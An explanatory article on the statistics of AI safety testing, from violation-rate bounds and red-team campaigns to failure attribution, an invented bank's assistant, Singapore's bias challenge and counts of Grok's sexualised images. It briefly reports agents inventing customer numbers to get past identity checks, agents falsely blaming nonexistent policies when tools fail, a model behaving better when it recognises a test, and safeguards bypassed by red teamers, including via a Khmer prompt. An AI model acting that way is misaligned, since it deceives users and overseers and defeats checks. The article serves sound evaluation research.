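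The bigger difficulty is that an auditor has to assume the rates. A clean result is strong evidence if the worse system fails on 1% of prompts and weak evidence if it fails on 0.01%, but the auditor is running the test largely because they don't know which applies. Kaur calls the rates used for the power calculations "defensible rather than authoritative" and notes that published estimates for the newest models are sparse. The upper bound of 0.57% for 520 clean prompts requires no assumption about the rate.

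### How many prompts a decision needs

An auditor can also reverse the calculation to find how many prompts a test needs. The number depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds between a higher violation rate and a lower one half its size. To justify release, the odds of the higher rate have to fall to 1 to 100. If the higher rate is 1%, that takes 915 prompts with no violations. At 0.1% it takes 9,204, and at 0.01% it takes 92,097.

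Kaur assumes that no tester can run more than 100,000 independent trials. With that many trials, finding no violations cannot even halve the odds of the higher rate against the lower one if the higher rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

The ceiling is a judgement about budgets, and larger tests are possible. Perez and colleagues' automated test had half a million questions, but generated questions can be so alike that a test of that size contains far fewer than 100,000 independent trials.

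Testers need more prompts to compare two versions of a system than to show, by finding zero violations, that one version's rate is low. Power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference is real. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts for each version to have 80% power to detect a fall in the violation rate from 1% to 0.5%. They need 4,670 if they also want to detect a change for the worse. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the power is only 23%. The old version would produce about five violations and the new one two or three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

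This calculation assumes separate samples for the two versions. Miller recommends sending both versions the same prompts and analysing the difference on each one, which largely cancels out the variation caused by some prompts being harder than others for any model. At best, when every prompt that still fails also failed before, the same approximation gives about 1,200 prompts instead of 3,700. The saving will usually be smaller because random variation in the replies makes the two sets of results less closely matched. Asking each question several times reduces that variation. In Miller's invented example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one would cut the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5.

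### A search as a single trial

So far the prompts have been fixed in advance. When a skilled person adapts each attempt to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, and a second trial needs a fresh start with a different person, or at least with no information carried over from the first.

A campaign can still be very informative. Suppose a red team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If it fails to break a model, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth, and an auditor who started at even odds now puts the probability that the model is unsafe at 10%. A fixed test comparing violation rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts without a violation to produce the same change.

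If the team would break 90% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones, the ratio of the two rates is one, and neither success nor failure indicates which kind of model it faced. The attack success rate on unsafe models alone would not reveal this, because it would be 90% however often the team broke acceptable ones. The team's results are useful evidence only if it breaks unsafe models much more often than acceptable ones. A team that breaks every model or none can't distinguish the two kinds. GAO's investigators, who got past the safeguards of all four chatbots, had this problem.

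To use this reasoning, an auditor has to know both success rates. Measuring the first requires a model known to be unsafe that the team can practise on. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures break them. The second rate is harder to measure, because someone has to establish that a model is acceptable before the team attacks it.

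Even a good reference model leaves wide uncertainty, because campaigns are expensive and testers will run few. If a team broke the reference model in nine campaigns out of ten, the exact interval for its success rate would run from 56% to almost 100%. Assuming the team would break an acceptable model 10% of the time, a success rate of 56% would mean that failing to break the real model only halves the odds that it is unsafe, instead of dividing them by nine. The evidence would be weaker still if the real model recognised when it was being tested and behaved better, since the reference model might not do so.

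### Estimating several rates together

The invented bank found violations in 6.0% of its outputs on investment advice but 0.4% on customer data, from 100 prompts each. The bank could calculate a separate interval for each rule. With so few prompts, some of the difference is probably due to chance, and a hierarchical model can allow for this. The model treats the four rates as coming from a common distribution, estimates that distribution's average and spread from all the data, and moves each rate towards the average. Rates from small or noisy groups move the most.

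Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues built software for this at the UK AI Security Institute and described it in *HiBayES* (2025). They argue that Miller's formulas are not enough, because the formulas need more data than evaluators can afford to collect in many tests of agents. According to the institute's shorter account of the work, also titled *HiBayES*, a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

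One of their demonstrations used a benchmark of agent tasks, with ten attempts at each task. The agents solved many tasks either every time or never. A model that let the chance of success vary within a group fitted these results better than one that assumed a single chance. The same would be true for the invented bank's patchy prompts.

Another demonstration shows how much an overall rate depends on its definition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the questions gives about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model put overall performance halfway between the two groups, at about 65%. Luettgau and colleagues regard the pooled figure as an overestimate, but it would be right for a user whose questions came in the same proportions.

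Their approach is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which rates are plausible before the test. It then produces a range that has a 95% probability of containing the rate, given the prior and the data. Many people incorrectly read confidence intervals this way.

The prior matters most when there are few violations or none. After 100 clean, independent prompts, a prior that considers every rate equally likely gives a 95% upper bound of 2.9%, close to the 3% from the rule of three. Suppose the invented bank's supplier argues that the assistant resembles an earlier product and chooses a prior equivalent to another 100 clean prompts. The upper bound falls to 1.5% without any further testing. Luettgau and colleagues reply that researchers state their priors openly and others can criticise them. That helps only if the reader of a safety report knows to look for the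 prior and can judge whether the resemblance is real.

One of their recommendations seems mistaken. They conclude that two models perform equally if one model's range lies entirely inside the other's. But a range can be wide simply because the test was small. If one assistant had a 3.0% violation rate in a large test and the other was sent only ten prompts, the second assistant's range would probably contain the first's, even though the bank would have learned very little about the second assistant.

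Keller and colleagues also use hierarchical models, though not necessarily Bayesian ones, and tried them on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. The hierarchical models gave similar scores to simple averages and narrower intervals for the wider population of questions, but they require more assumptions about the data. They can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, but they were more consistent on individual questions about tables than on those about logical validity. In a safety test, the same analysis would distinguish an assistant whose failures are concentrated on certain prompts from one that fails at a similar rate on all of them.

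Other researchers still use confidence intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces evalstats, software for small tests, and describes a Bayesian version as an exciting direction for future work. The paper doesn't include a user study, and it raises the possibility that people will ignore the uncertainty when they make decisions, even if it is calculated well.

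### Forecasting failures that the test did not contain

Kaur's limit on rare harms applies to tests that record only a yes or no for each trial. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* avoids the limit by estimating the probability of a violation for every prompt, so a test with no violations can still show how likely some prompts were to produce one.

The method uses the ten prompts with the highest chances. If p is a prompt's chance of producing the behaviour, the researchers transform it into a score and fit a straight line:

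- Score = −ln(−ln p)
- ln(share of prompts that score higher) ≈ a × score + b

They estimate a and b from the ten prompts and extend the line to rarer ones. A test of 1,000 prompts covers chances only up to the top one in 1,000. The line predicts the chance at the top one in 100,000, which is roughly the chance for the worst prompt in a deployment that receives 100,000 prompts.

The researchers tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the single worst prompt were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the top ten, underestimated the worst prompt's risk 72% of the time, while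 the new method underestimated it 34% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is.

A tenfold error is large for a launch decision. If the forecast is one failure in 100,000, the true rate could be one in 10,000 or one in a million, and in a substantial minority of cases the error was even larger. The forecasts also have no uncertainty estimates, though they depend on only ten prompts and would change with a different test set.

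Most of the experiments used the model's internal probabilities for a particular harmful sentence. An outside tester may not be able to see those probabilities, and a harmful reply can be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a key term. They predicted whether the worst prompt's chance of producing the term would exceed one half, and were correct 75% of the time, but this method requires far more sampling than an ordinary test.

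The method assumes that deployment prompts come from the same source as test prompts. The researchers checked forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, and none of the simulated attackers learned from a refusal. The invented bank could use such a forecast for customers who ask much the same questions next year as this year. A fraudster who rewrites a request after each refusal draws from a different set of prompts, so the straight line can't estimate how often they would succeed.

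## Breaking violations down by cause

The invented bank could narrow the interval around its 3.0% by sending more prompts, but its engineers still wouldn't know what to change. They need the violations sorted by cause, and people use "cause" to mean three different things.

### Policy area, input type and failing component

Suppose a customer asks the invented bank's assistant where to put a lump sum from her pension. In the bank's document store, the assistant finds a leaflet from when the bank was still licensed to give advice, and it recommends a fund from that leaflet. For a compliance officer, the cause of this violation is the policy area, meaning the rule the reply broke, which is the ban on unlicensed investment advice. For the person planning the next test, the cause is the input type, a plain question with no attempt to deceive. For an engineer, the cause is the failing component,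 the part of the system that let the violation through, which here is the document store.

Managers and regulators mostly need the policy area, because the legal consequences depend on which rule the assistant broke. Testers can take policy areas from the bank's own rules or from a standard list, such as the hazard categories of the industry consortium MLCommons. The input type shows which customers are likely to run into a violation, and whether someone has to provoke it. Engineers need the failing component, because only that shows them where to start work.

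A report can easily present a breakdown by policy area as if it were a breakdown by cause. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) looks for the root causes of unsafe behaviour in 2,970 runs of agents that handle customers' transactions, and sorts the violations into skipped authentication, missing authorisation and false data. In the retail setting, more than 93% of the safety failures of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, involved false data, because the model invented customer or order numbers to get past the identity check. This is useful, but the categories are closer to policy areas than to components, so the remedy could still be a new instruction, a stricter check in the order system or a different model.

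### What the bank's 3.0% hides

The invented bank's testers read the records of all 60 violations and give each one a single label for the failing component:

- **Outdated document:** the reply followed a page that the bank should have withdrawn.
- **Missing instruction:** the bank's standing instructions didn't cover the case.
- **Filter miss:** the output filter should have blocked this kind of reply and let it through.
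- **Model ignored an instruction:** the instructions covered the case, the model broke them, and the filter doesn't screen for this kind of reply.

| Policy area (invented bank) | Outdated document | Missing instruction | Filter miss | Model ignored an instruction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed investment advice | 20 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 30 |
| Help with fraud | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Discriminatory statements on credit | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
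| Disclosure of another customer's data | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All areas | 24 | 12 | 14 | 10 | 60 |

Of the 60 violations, 36 come from the bank's own documents and instructions. The testers attributed only ten, or 0.5% of outputs, to the model. A better model given the same leaflet might well recommend the same fund, but a reader who sees only "3.0% of outputs" might blame the model and look for a safer one.

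The table also shows how misleading an improvement in the total could be. If the bank withdrew its outdated documents and nothing else changed, the rate would fall from 3.0% to 1.8%, but the assistant would still help with fraud and disclose customers' data as often as before. Withdrawing the documents may also take little work. The violations are concentrated on a few prompts, so the 20 in the largest cell could come from as few as four prompts and a single leaflet.

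Some of the zeros don't show that the filter works. For example, it has no misses on investment advice only because it doesn't screen for it.

The 12 filter misses on fraud also lack a denominator. They are a poor record if the filter should have blocked 13 replies and a good one if it should have blocked 400. The violation count excludes replies that the filter blocked, because those never reached a customer. Suppose the bank checks its logs and finds that the filter blocked 48 replies on fraud. It then missed 12 of 60, or 20%. The model had written 66 replies that helped with fraud, or 13.2% of its 500 outputs in this area, although only 3.6% got through. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), which tests agents in simulated financial transactions, separates attempted violations from completed ones because safeguards outside the model can prevent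 harm even when the model still attempts violations.

### Published lists of failure types

The invented bank chose its four labels to fit its own assistant. Several organisations have published more general lists, or taxonomies, for AI agents. Microsoft's AI red team released one in April 2025. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presents it as a continuation of earlier lists for machine learning systems. The team based the list on interviews, joint exercises with other companies and its own early experience, so the first version was largely a forecast of what might go wrong.

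A year of testing real agents led to a second version, described in Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026). It adds seven categories:

- tampering with the plugins and tools that an agent relies on
- redirecting the agent's goal
- false claims of authority between agents
- instructions hidden in what an agent sees on a screen
- misleading material planted early in a session
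- abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools
- disclosure of the agent's own internal design

These categories combine all three meanings of cause. Disclosing the internal design is something an agent does wrong, planted material is a type of input, and a plugin is a component. One incident could belong to several of them, so counts by category wouldn't add up to the number of incidents.

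Microsoft doesn't publish counts. Its red teamers got around human approval steps at "very high frequency" and found attacks through outside content and through an agent's stored memory at "high frequency". Without the number of systems tested, a reader can't tell whether "high" means a third of them or nearly all. This matters less for the use Microsoft recommends, which is checking whether each failure on the list could occur in one's own system.

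Cemri and colleagues took a more quantitative approach in 2025 with a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems. Human annotators first identified 14 types of failure in five multi-agent frameworks on 150 tasks, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The types fall into three groups: poor design or specification, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a later collection of more than 1,600 labelled runs from seven frameworks, still with 14 types.

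Most research on tracing failures to components, including the work by Cemri's team, is about agents that failed to complete a task. An agent can fail a task without breaking a rule. The methods should still mostly carry over to policy violations, since in both cases someone has to work out from a long record which component went wrong.

### Reading the record

Evaluators usually find the failing component by reading the record of a run and labeling it. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts label 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, naming the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. This took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels, and they settled the doubtful cases by discussion.

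Other teams have measured how often labellers agree before discussing their labels. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, report a Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa) of 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step, over 220 failed runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports an overlap between labellers' choices of 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for narrow ones, not corrected for chance. People seem to agree fairly well on which part of a system failed, and less well on finer distinctions. The invented bank's four labels are probably about as fine as its testers can apply consistently.

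In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, annotators of 536 failed runs found it easier to locate the mistake than to classify it. All three annotators picked exactly the same step in 74% of the runs, but the kappa for the main type of failure was only 0.62.

Language models can do the labelling faster, but less reliably. The best accuracy in Zhang's study was 53.5% for identifying the right agent and 14.2% for identifying the right step. Chen and colleagues reached 65.9% and 30.3% by giving the labelling model each component's inputs as well as its outputs. With only the outputs, accuracy dropped to 54% and 17%. The bank should therefore log the documents the assistant retrieved, the instructions in force and the filter's decision on each reply. Without these records, nobody could tell whether bad advice came from an outdated document or the model invented it.

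Some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the labels. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of the runs that Zhang's experts had labelled and classed 14 of the labels as uncertain. GPT-5 named the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. Replacing people with several models doesn't remove the problem, since *MAESTRO* (2026) found that model judges with the same inputs and definitions could still disagree about the type of failure.

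A record can also point to the wrong component. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tested agents with 30 harmless requests and 12 simulated business tools that could fail without an error message. When a tool returned nothing, the agents often told the user that a nonexistent privacy or authorisation policy prevented them from helping. Someone labelling these conversations would record an over-refusal and might loosen the safety instructions, even though the fault was in the database connection.

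Outsiders have even less evidence about causes, because public reports of damage by coding agents rarely include the agent's internal record. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) collects such reports. It examines 15 incidents from the three most common groups and attributes nine to the model and six to the software around it. The exact 95% confidence interval for the model's share runs from 32% to 84%, so the sample is too small to show which of the two causes such incidents more often.

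### When two components fail together

In each of the invented bank's 12 filter misses on fraud, the model wrote a reply that its instructions prohibited, and the filter let it through. If either the model or the filter had worked correctly, no customer would have seen the reply.

Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it, with everything before it unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success. By this definition, both the model's mistake and the filter's were decisive. When a run has several decisive mistakes, they blame the earliest, and so does *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Chen and colleagues use nearly the opposite rule. If a later component was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it, they blame that component, because the run could still have been saved until then.

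The bank's labels follow Chen's rule. Under Zhang's, all 14 filter misses would move to the model, assuming that the instructions covered those cases:

| Labelling rule (invented bank) | Outdated document | Missing instruction | Filter miss | Model ignored an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the component that should have caught the mistake | 24 | 12 | 14 | 10 |
| Blame the earliest decisive mistake | 24 | 12 | 0 | 24 |

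Both rows describe the same assistant and the same 60 violations. A manager who saw only the first row might buy a better filter, while one who saw only the second might replace the model. Either rule is acceptable, but a report that doesn't state which one it used is nearly useless for this decision.

Fixing the earliest mistake would often prevent the most trouble later. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an analysis of 170 unsafe agent runs, 55% went wrong within the agent's first two turns. But blaming only the earliest mistake hides later failures to catch it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* concludes that the first mistake is not always the main problem, because agents often receive a correction or new evidence and still don't change their answer.

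The bank could also allow several causes per violation. *ASCon* (2026) defines the cause of a failed run as a set that can contain several agents, steps and types of failure. The bank would then report that the model contributed to 24 violations and the filter to 14, and warn readers that the columns add up to more than 60.

### Changing one component and running the test again

A cause label assigned from a transcript is a hypothesis about what would have happened if one component had worked. Testers can check it by changing only that component and sending the prompt again.

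Ma and colleagues tested possible causes of failure in runs of Magentic-One, a system of cooperating agents. GPT-4o read the record of each failed run and suggested where the run had gone wrong. The researchers then restored the system to that point, edited the suspect plan or message and let it continue, three times per suggestion. They counted a suggestion as validated if at least two of the three new runs succeeded, and as refuted if the agents followed the edit in at least two runs but made little or no progress.

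They tested 234 suggestions across three sets of tasks. They validated 49, partly validated 16 and refuted 46. In one refuted case, GPT-4o had blamed the web-browsing agent for failing to find a file that the agent had already opened. The explanation sounded plausible, and only the new run showed that it was wrong. Rerunning gives stronger evidence than reading, but it left the other 123 suggestions unresolved, often because the agents couldn't or didn't carry out the edited instruction.

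Changing a component and rerunning the system also needs a control, because an unchanged system may behave differently the second time. When Luan and colleagues simply restarted their 536 failed runs, the same failure came back only 68% of the time, even at temperature zero. Most of the other restarts failed in a new way. Of 54 runs that had originally succeeded, 39 failed at least once in three repeats. If a tester changes a component, reruns once and no longer sees the original failure, the change may therefore not have fixed it.

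To reduce this noise, Luan's team replayed the recorded steps up to the suspected mistake, then let the system run freely. This raised the share of failures that recurred to 81%. Intervening at a step with visible symptoms of trouble repaired 20% of the failed runs, compared with 4% for a random step and 1% for the last step. This shows that retrying alone isn't enough, but not how much the choice of step contributed, because the system received advice on the symptom only at the steps with symptoms.

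The invented bank's testers could run a simpler version by sending the pension prompt 20 times with the old leaflet in the document store and 20 times without it. If they got ten violations with the leaflet and one without, they could be fairly confident that the leaflet was a cause. The filter is even easier to test. They can pass the stored replies through a new version of it, so the model's randomness doesn't affect the result.

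Even a well-controlled rerun may not identify a single cause. Correcting either the model or the filter would prevent the violation in the fraud replies, so reruns would identify both as causes. Ma and colleagues likewise found failures that several different edits could each repair. Reruns can also miss both causes when either fault is enough to produce the violation. Suppose the instructions also fail to prohibit fund recommendations, and the model makes them with or without the leaflet. If the model also follows a leaflet over its instructions, the violation will continue whether testers remove only the leaflet or add only the prohibition. They would conclude that neither component was at fault unless they also tried the two changes together.

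The effect of a component can also depend on the rest of the system. *RAIL Guard* (2026) measured how often agents took unsafe actions with and without various guardrails, in 1,600 runs per condition. Without a guardrail, the rate was 10.6% overall and ranged from 8.0% to 16.8% across four models. No single guardrail was best for every model. If the bank changes its model, it will have to test the filter again.

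### When the mix of inputs changes

A breakdown by input type can reverse the conclusion drawn from an overall rate. Suppose the invented bank tests an old and a new release of its assistant with 1,000 prompts each. Adversarial prompts make up a tenth of the first test set and half of the second, because the red team wrote many more of them between the two tests.

| Release (invented) | Plain prompts | Adversarial prompts | All prompts |
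|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 9 of 900 (1.0%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 29 of 1,000 (2.9%) |
| New | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 75 of 500 (15%) | 79 of 1,000 (7.9%) |

The new release does better on both plain and adversarial prompts, yet its overall violation rate is almost three times as high. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. The overall rate is an average weighted by the number of prompts of each type, and the new test has a far larger share of the type on which both releases do badly.

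The bank can correct for this by applying the same weights to both releases. With nine plain prompts for every adversarial one, the new release has a rate of 0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 15%, or 2.2%, against 2.9% for the old one. With equal numbers of each, the rates are 7.9% and 10.5%. The new release ranks better under any weights because it has a lower rate on both types of prompt. If it were better on one type and worse on the other, the ranking would depend on the weights. This example illustrates Chouldechova and colleagues' requirement that two rates refer to the same distribution of attacks.

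The example treats the percentages as known. If the bank had only these counts, it couldn't be sure the new release was better, since chance could easily produce the difference between 20 of 100 and 75 of 500.

Teams often run into this problem when they improve their tests. Adding the prompts that caused violations in the last release is good practice, but it tends to make the next release look worse.

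### Singapore's breakdown by language and type of bias

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published one of the more detailed breakdowns by policy area and input type. In November 2024, IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence brought together 54 experts in language and culture from nine Asian countries. Participants looked for cultural bias in four language models, first in English and then in a language of their own country. The organisers told them to write as ordinary users would and not to attack the models. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), participants flagged 2,209 replies as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them.

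| Type of bias | Share of all accepted replies | Flagged replies accepted, English | Flagged replies accepted, regional languages | Flagged replies accepted, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 26.1% | 47.2% | 69.6% | 61.1% |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 22.8% | 55.6% | 63.8% | 60.4% |
| Geography or national identity | 22.6% | 48.9% | 64.8% | 59.2% |
| Socio-economic | 19.0% | 46.2% | 66.2% | 59.4% |
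| Specific to one country | 9.5% | 44.3% | 77.3% | 64.1% |
| All | 100% | 49.2% | 67.2% | 60.4% |

IMDA's "success rates" are the percentages of replies flagged by participants that annotators then accepted, although IMDA in one place describes them as shares of all prompts. In English, annotators agreed with half of the participants' complaints, which doesn't mean that the models gave biased answers to half of the prompts. The rates depend on how strict the participants and annotators were, as well as on the models' behavior.

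The share of accepted replies is an even weaker guide. IMDA reports that gender bias had the largest share, 26.1%, and suggests that such figures could help developers decide where to strengthen safeguards. But gender also accounted for 25.8% of the flagged replies, so it leads mainly because participants submitted more examples of it. With the two languages combined, annotators accepted between 59% and 64% of the flagged replies for every type of bias. Shares could mislead the invented bank in the same way. If it withdrew its outdated documents, filter misses would rise from 23% to 39% of its violations, although the filter would still make the same 14 mistakes.

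The difference between English and the regional languages is much too large to be chance. IMDA takes it as a sign that safeguards work less well outside English, which is plausible, but it acknowledges several other explanations. Participants may have written better prompts in their own languages, and the prompts for each model differed. Staff affiliated with IMDA graded the English replies, while each country appointed someone to grade the replies in its own language. If the national annotators were more alert to local stereotypes, they would have accepted more flags even if the models had behaved identically.

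IMDA's second challenge tested applications for leaks of protected data. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that it took place in January 2026 with more than 80 participants from 14 countries. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) gives an example in which only the language changed. A participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to extract the data from an application in English, but only one simple question in Khmer. This example covers a single participant and a single application, and IMDA found that the applications sometimes protected their data and sometimes revealed it in response to the same prompt. A fair comparison would need many participants, with some starting in each language so that experience from the first attempt didn't always favor the same language.

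### Small cells and chance findings

Breaking violations down by more categories leaves fewer in each cell. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* breaks its 170 unsafe runs down by 12 models and 16 types of risk. A full cross-table would have 192 cells, with an average of less than one run in each. Overall, 79 of the unsafe runs (46.5%) crossed a limit on the agent's authority or skipped a required confirmation, which is enough runs to make the percentage fairly reliable. A figure for one model on one type of risk might be based on a single run.

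The invented bank's table also has too few customer-data violations to show that the two components are equally to blame. It lists one filter miss and one case of the model ignoring an instruction. The exact confidence interval for one violation in 500 independent outputs runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%. Investigating each leak individually, as a penetration tester would, will be more useful than comparing their frequencies.

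Looking at many cells also makes it likely that one will stand out by chance. If the bank compares two identical releases on all 16 cells, and each comparison has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. The pattern in Singapore's English results could easily be due to chance. Race, religion or ethnicity stands out at 55.6%, but a standard test for differences among the five types gives a p-value of 0.29, meaning that differences at least this large would appear 29% of the time if annotators were equally likely to accept every type. For the regional languages, the p-value is 0.06. Both tests treat the flagged replies as independent, but one participant could flag many similar replies, so the differences probably look more significant than they are.

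Luan and colleagues use the Holm correction, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. For the bank's 16 cells, the testers would sort the p-values from smallest to largest. They would compare the smallest with 0.05/16, the next with 0.05/15, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. They would treat only the differences before that point as established.

If the bank repeats its test at the same size after a repair, a cell has to fall from at least ten violations to none to pass the first step, even if every output is independent. Only two of the 16 cells, outdated documents on investment advice and filter misses on fraud, have that many violations. The bank could eliminate all the violations in the other 14 cells and still be unable to prove it for any single cell.

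Instead of comparing every cell, the testers can name the two or three they care about before they see the results, which makes the correction for multiple comparisons much milder. They can also merge cells that would lead to the same repair. If an unexpected cell stands out, they can retest it with new prompts of that type, so that the evidence for the finding doesn't come from the same data that suggested it.

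## From the test set to real use

The invented bank's testers could compare two releases fairly once they applied the same weights to both. If they base those weights on the questions customers actually ask, the same calculation estimates prevalence, the share of outputs in real use that are violations. Prevalence can differ greatly from the violation rate on a test set, because testers write prompts to find violations, while most customers ask ordinary questions, such as why a payment hasn't arrived.

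### Reweighting a test result

The calculation takes the violation rate for each type of input and weights it by how common that type is:

- Estimated prevalence = sum over input types of (share in real use × violation rate)

So far the bank has tested only its four prohibitions. Suppose it measures the traffic shares below in a small pilot, and also sends the assistant 300 ordinary questions about card fees and opening hours and finds no violations.

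| Subject (invented bank) | Share of the 400 prompts | Share in real use | Violation rate | Expected violations per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 25% | 5% | 6.0% | 300 |
| Help with fraud | 25% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 7.2 |
| Credit decisions | 25% | 4% | 2.0% | 80 |
| Other customers' data | 25% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4 |
| Anything else | 0% | 90.7% | 0% | 0 |

The estimated prevalence in real use is about 0.39%, roughly an eighth of the 3.0% in the test. Fraud made up 30% of the violations in the test but would make up only 2% in real use.

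The least certain number in the table is the zero for ordinary questions. By the rule of three, 300 prompts without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%. Ordinary questions make up nine tenths of the traffic, so they could add 0.9 percentage points to the prevalence, more than twice as much as everything else combined. To estimate prevalence, a tester should therefore include many ordinary questions, whereas a red team would include few.

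The formula also assumes that the test prompts of each type are as hard as the real ones, which is probably false. The bank's testers wrote their investment prompts to draw out a recommendation, while many customers with a question about investments only want a form, so 6.0% is probably too high for real investment questions. The estimate also holds only while each type's share of real prompts stays the same. If a fall in the stock market doubled the number of investment questions, the prevalence would rise to about 0.7% with no change in the assistant.

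These assumptions don't hold at all for attackers, who choose inputs that work. At a violation rate of 3.6%, 200 requests for help with fraud would yield about seven violations. But the violations in the test came from a few prompts that each failed about half the time. A fraudster who finds one of those prompts and sends only that will get about 100 violations from 200 requests. If the bank handles 100,000 requests a month, its overall prevalence would rise only from 0.39% to 0.48%, which a manager might mistake for noise. Last month's traffic can't supply the right weights, because they depend on what attackers have found since. A best-of-k rate or the effort needed to find a working method is a more useful measure of the risk from attackers than a weighted average.

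### Public test sets and real queries

Reweighting works only if the test contains every type of input that matters, and public test sets are narrow. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another list of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations between real users and chatbots. On two measures of similarity, the test prompts scored more than three times as high against one another as against the real queries. The scores were 0.18 and 0.057 on the measure that used the words in the texts, and 0.19 and 0.055 on the one that used a neural network's representation of their meaning.

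Kaur also calculated distances between whole collections. AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so the two don't appear to be samples of the same kind of traffic.

A list of harmful requests would naturally read differently from ordinary chat, and that difference doesn't prove that the violation rates differ. But Kaur also argues, on logical grounds alone, that a test with no violations limits the rate only for inputs like those in the test, unless something connects them to real use. A system could complete the test without a violation and still fail on a type of question that the test leaves out and that makes up nearly all real traffic.

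The comparison covers only ordinary use. AdvBench could differ greatly from ordinary queries and still resemble what real attackers send, as its designers intended. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none, and considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

### Sampling real outputs

Once a system is in use, its operator can measure prevalence directly by judging a random sample of outputs. Social platforms have long done this with posts that break their rules. YouTube publishes a violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that violate its policies, and Meta publishes similar prevalence figures for Facebook and Instagram. Both companies count views, so a prohibited video counts for more the more views it gets. A private chatbot reply normally has one reader, so the invented bank can count replies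 instead.

When violations are rare, estimating their prevalence precisely takes a large random sample. If the bank's prevalence is 0.39%, a sample of 2,000 replies would contain about eight violations, and the 95% interval would run from about 0.2% to 0.8%. Searching where violations are more common is a sensible way to find them. OpenAI has models search past conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, and finds these conversations roughly twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. But the rate among those conversations would overstate the overall prevalence. To estimate that, OpenAI would also need to sample the other conversations and weight the two groups by size.

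### Counting Grok's sexualised images

Outsiders can rarely sample real conversations with chatbots, because most are private. Bengio and colleagues note that harms from AI-generated content, such as scams and intimate images made without consent, are well documented, but that systematic data on how common they are remain limited. Grok was an exception around New Year 2026, because it posted the images it made for users publicly on the social network X.

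The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made over 11 days from 29 December. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to the total gives about 3.0 million sexualised images. The New York Times (2026) reported that the sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which CCDH estimated a total of more than 23,000.

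Random sampling adds little error to the larger figure. With 20,000 random images, the 95% margin of error on the 65% is about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images. The estimate for children has a proportionally wider range, from about 19,000 to 28,000 images, because it is based on only 101 images.

The classifier matters much more. CCDH reportedly gave its accuracy as an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged images that really are sexualised, with the true positive rate (TPR):

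- F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

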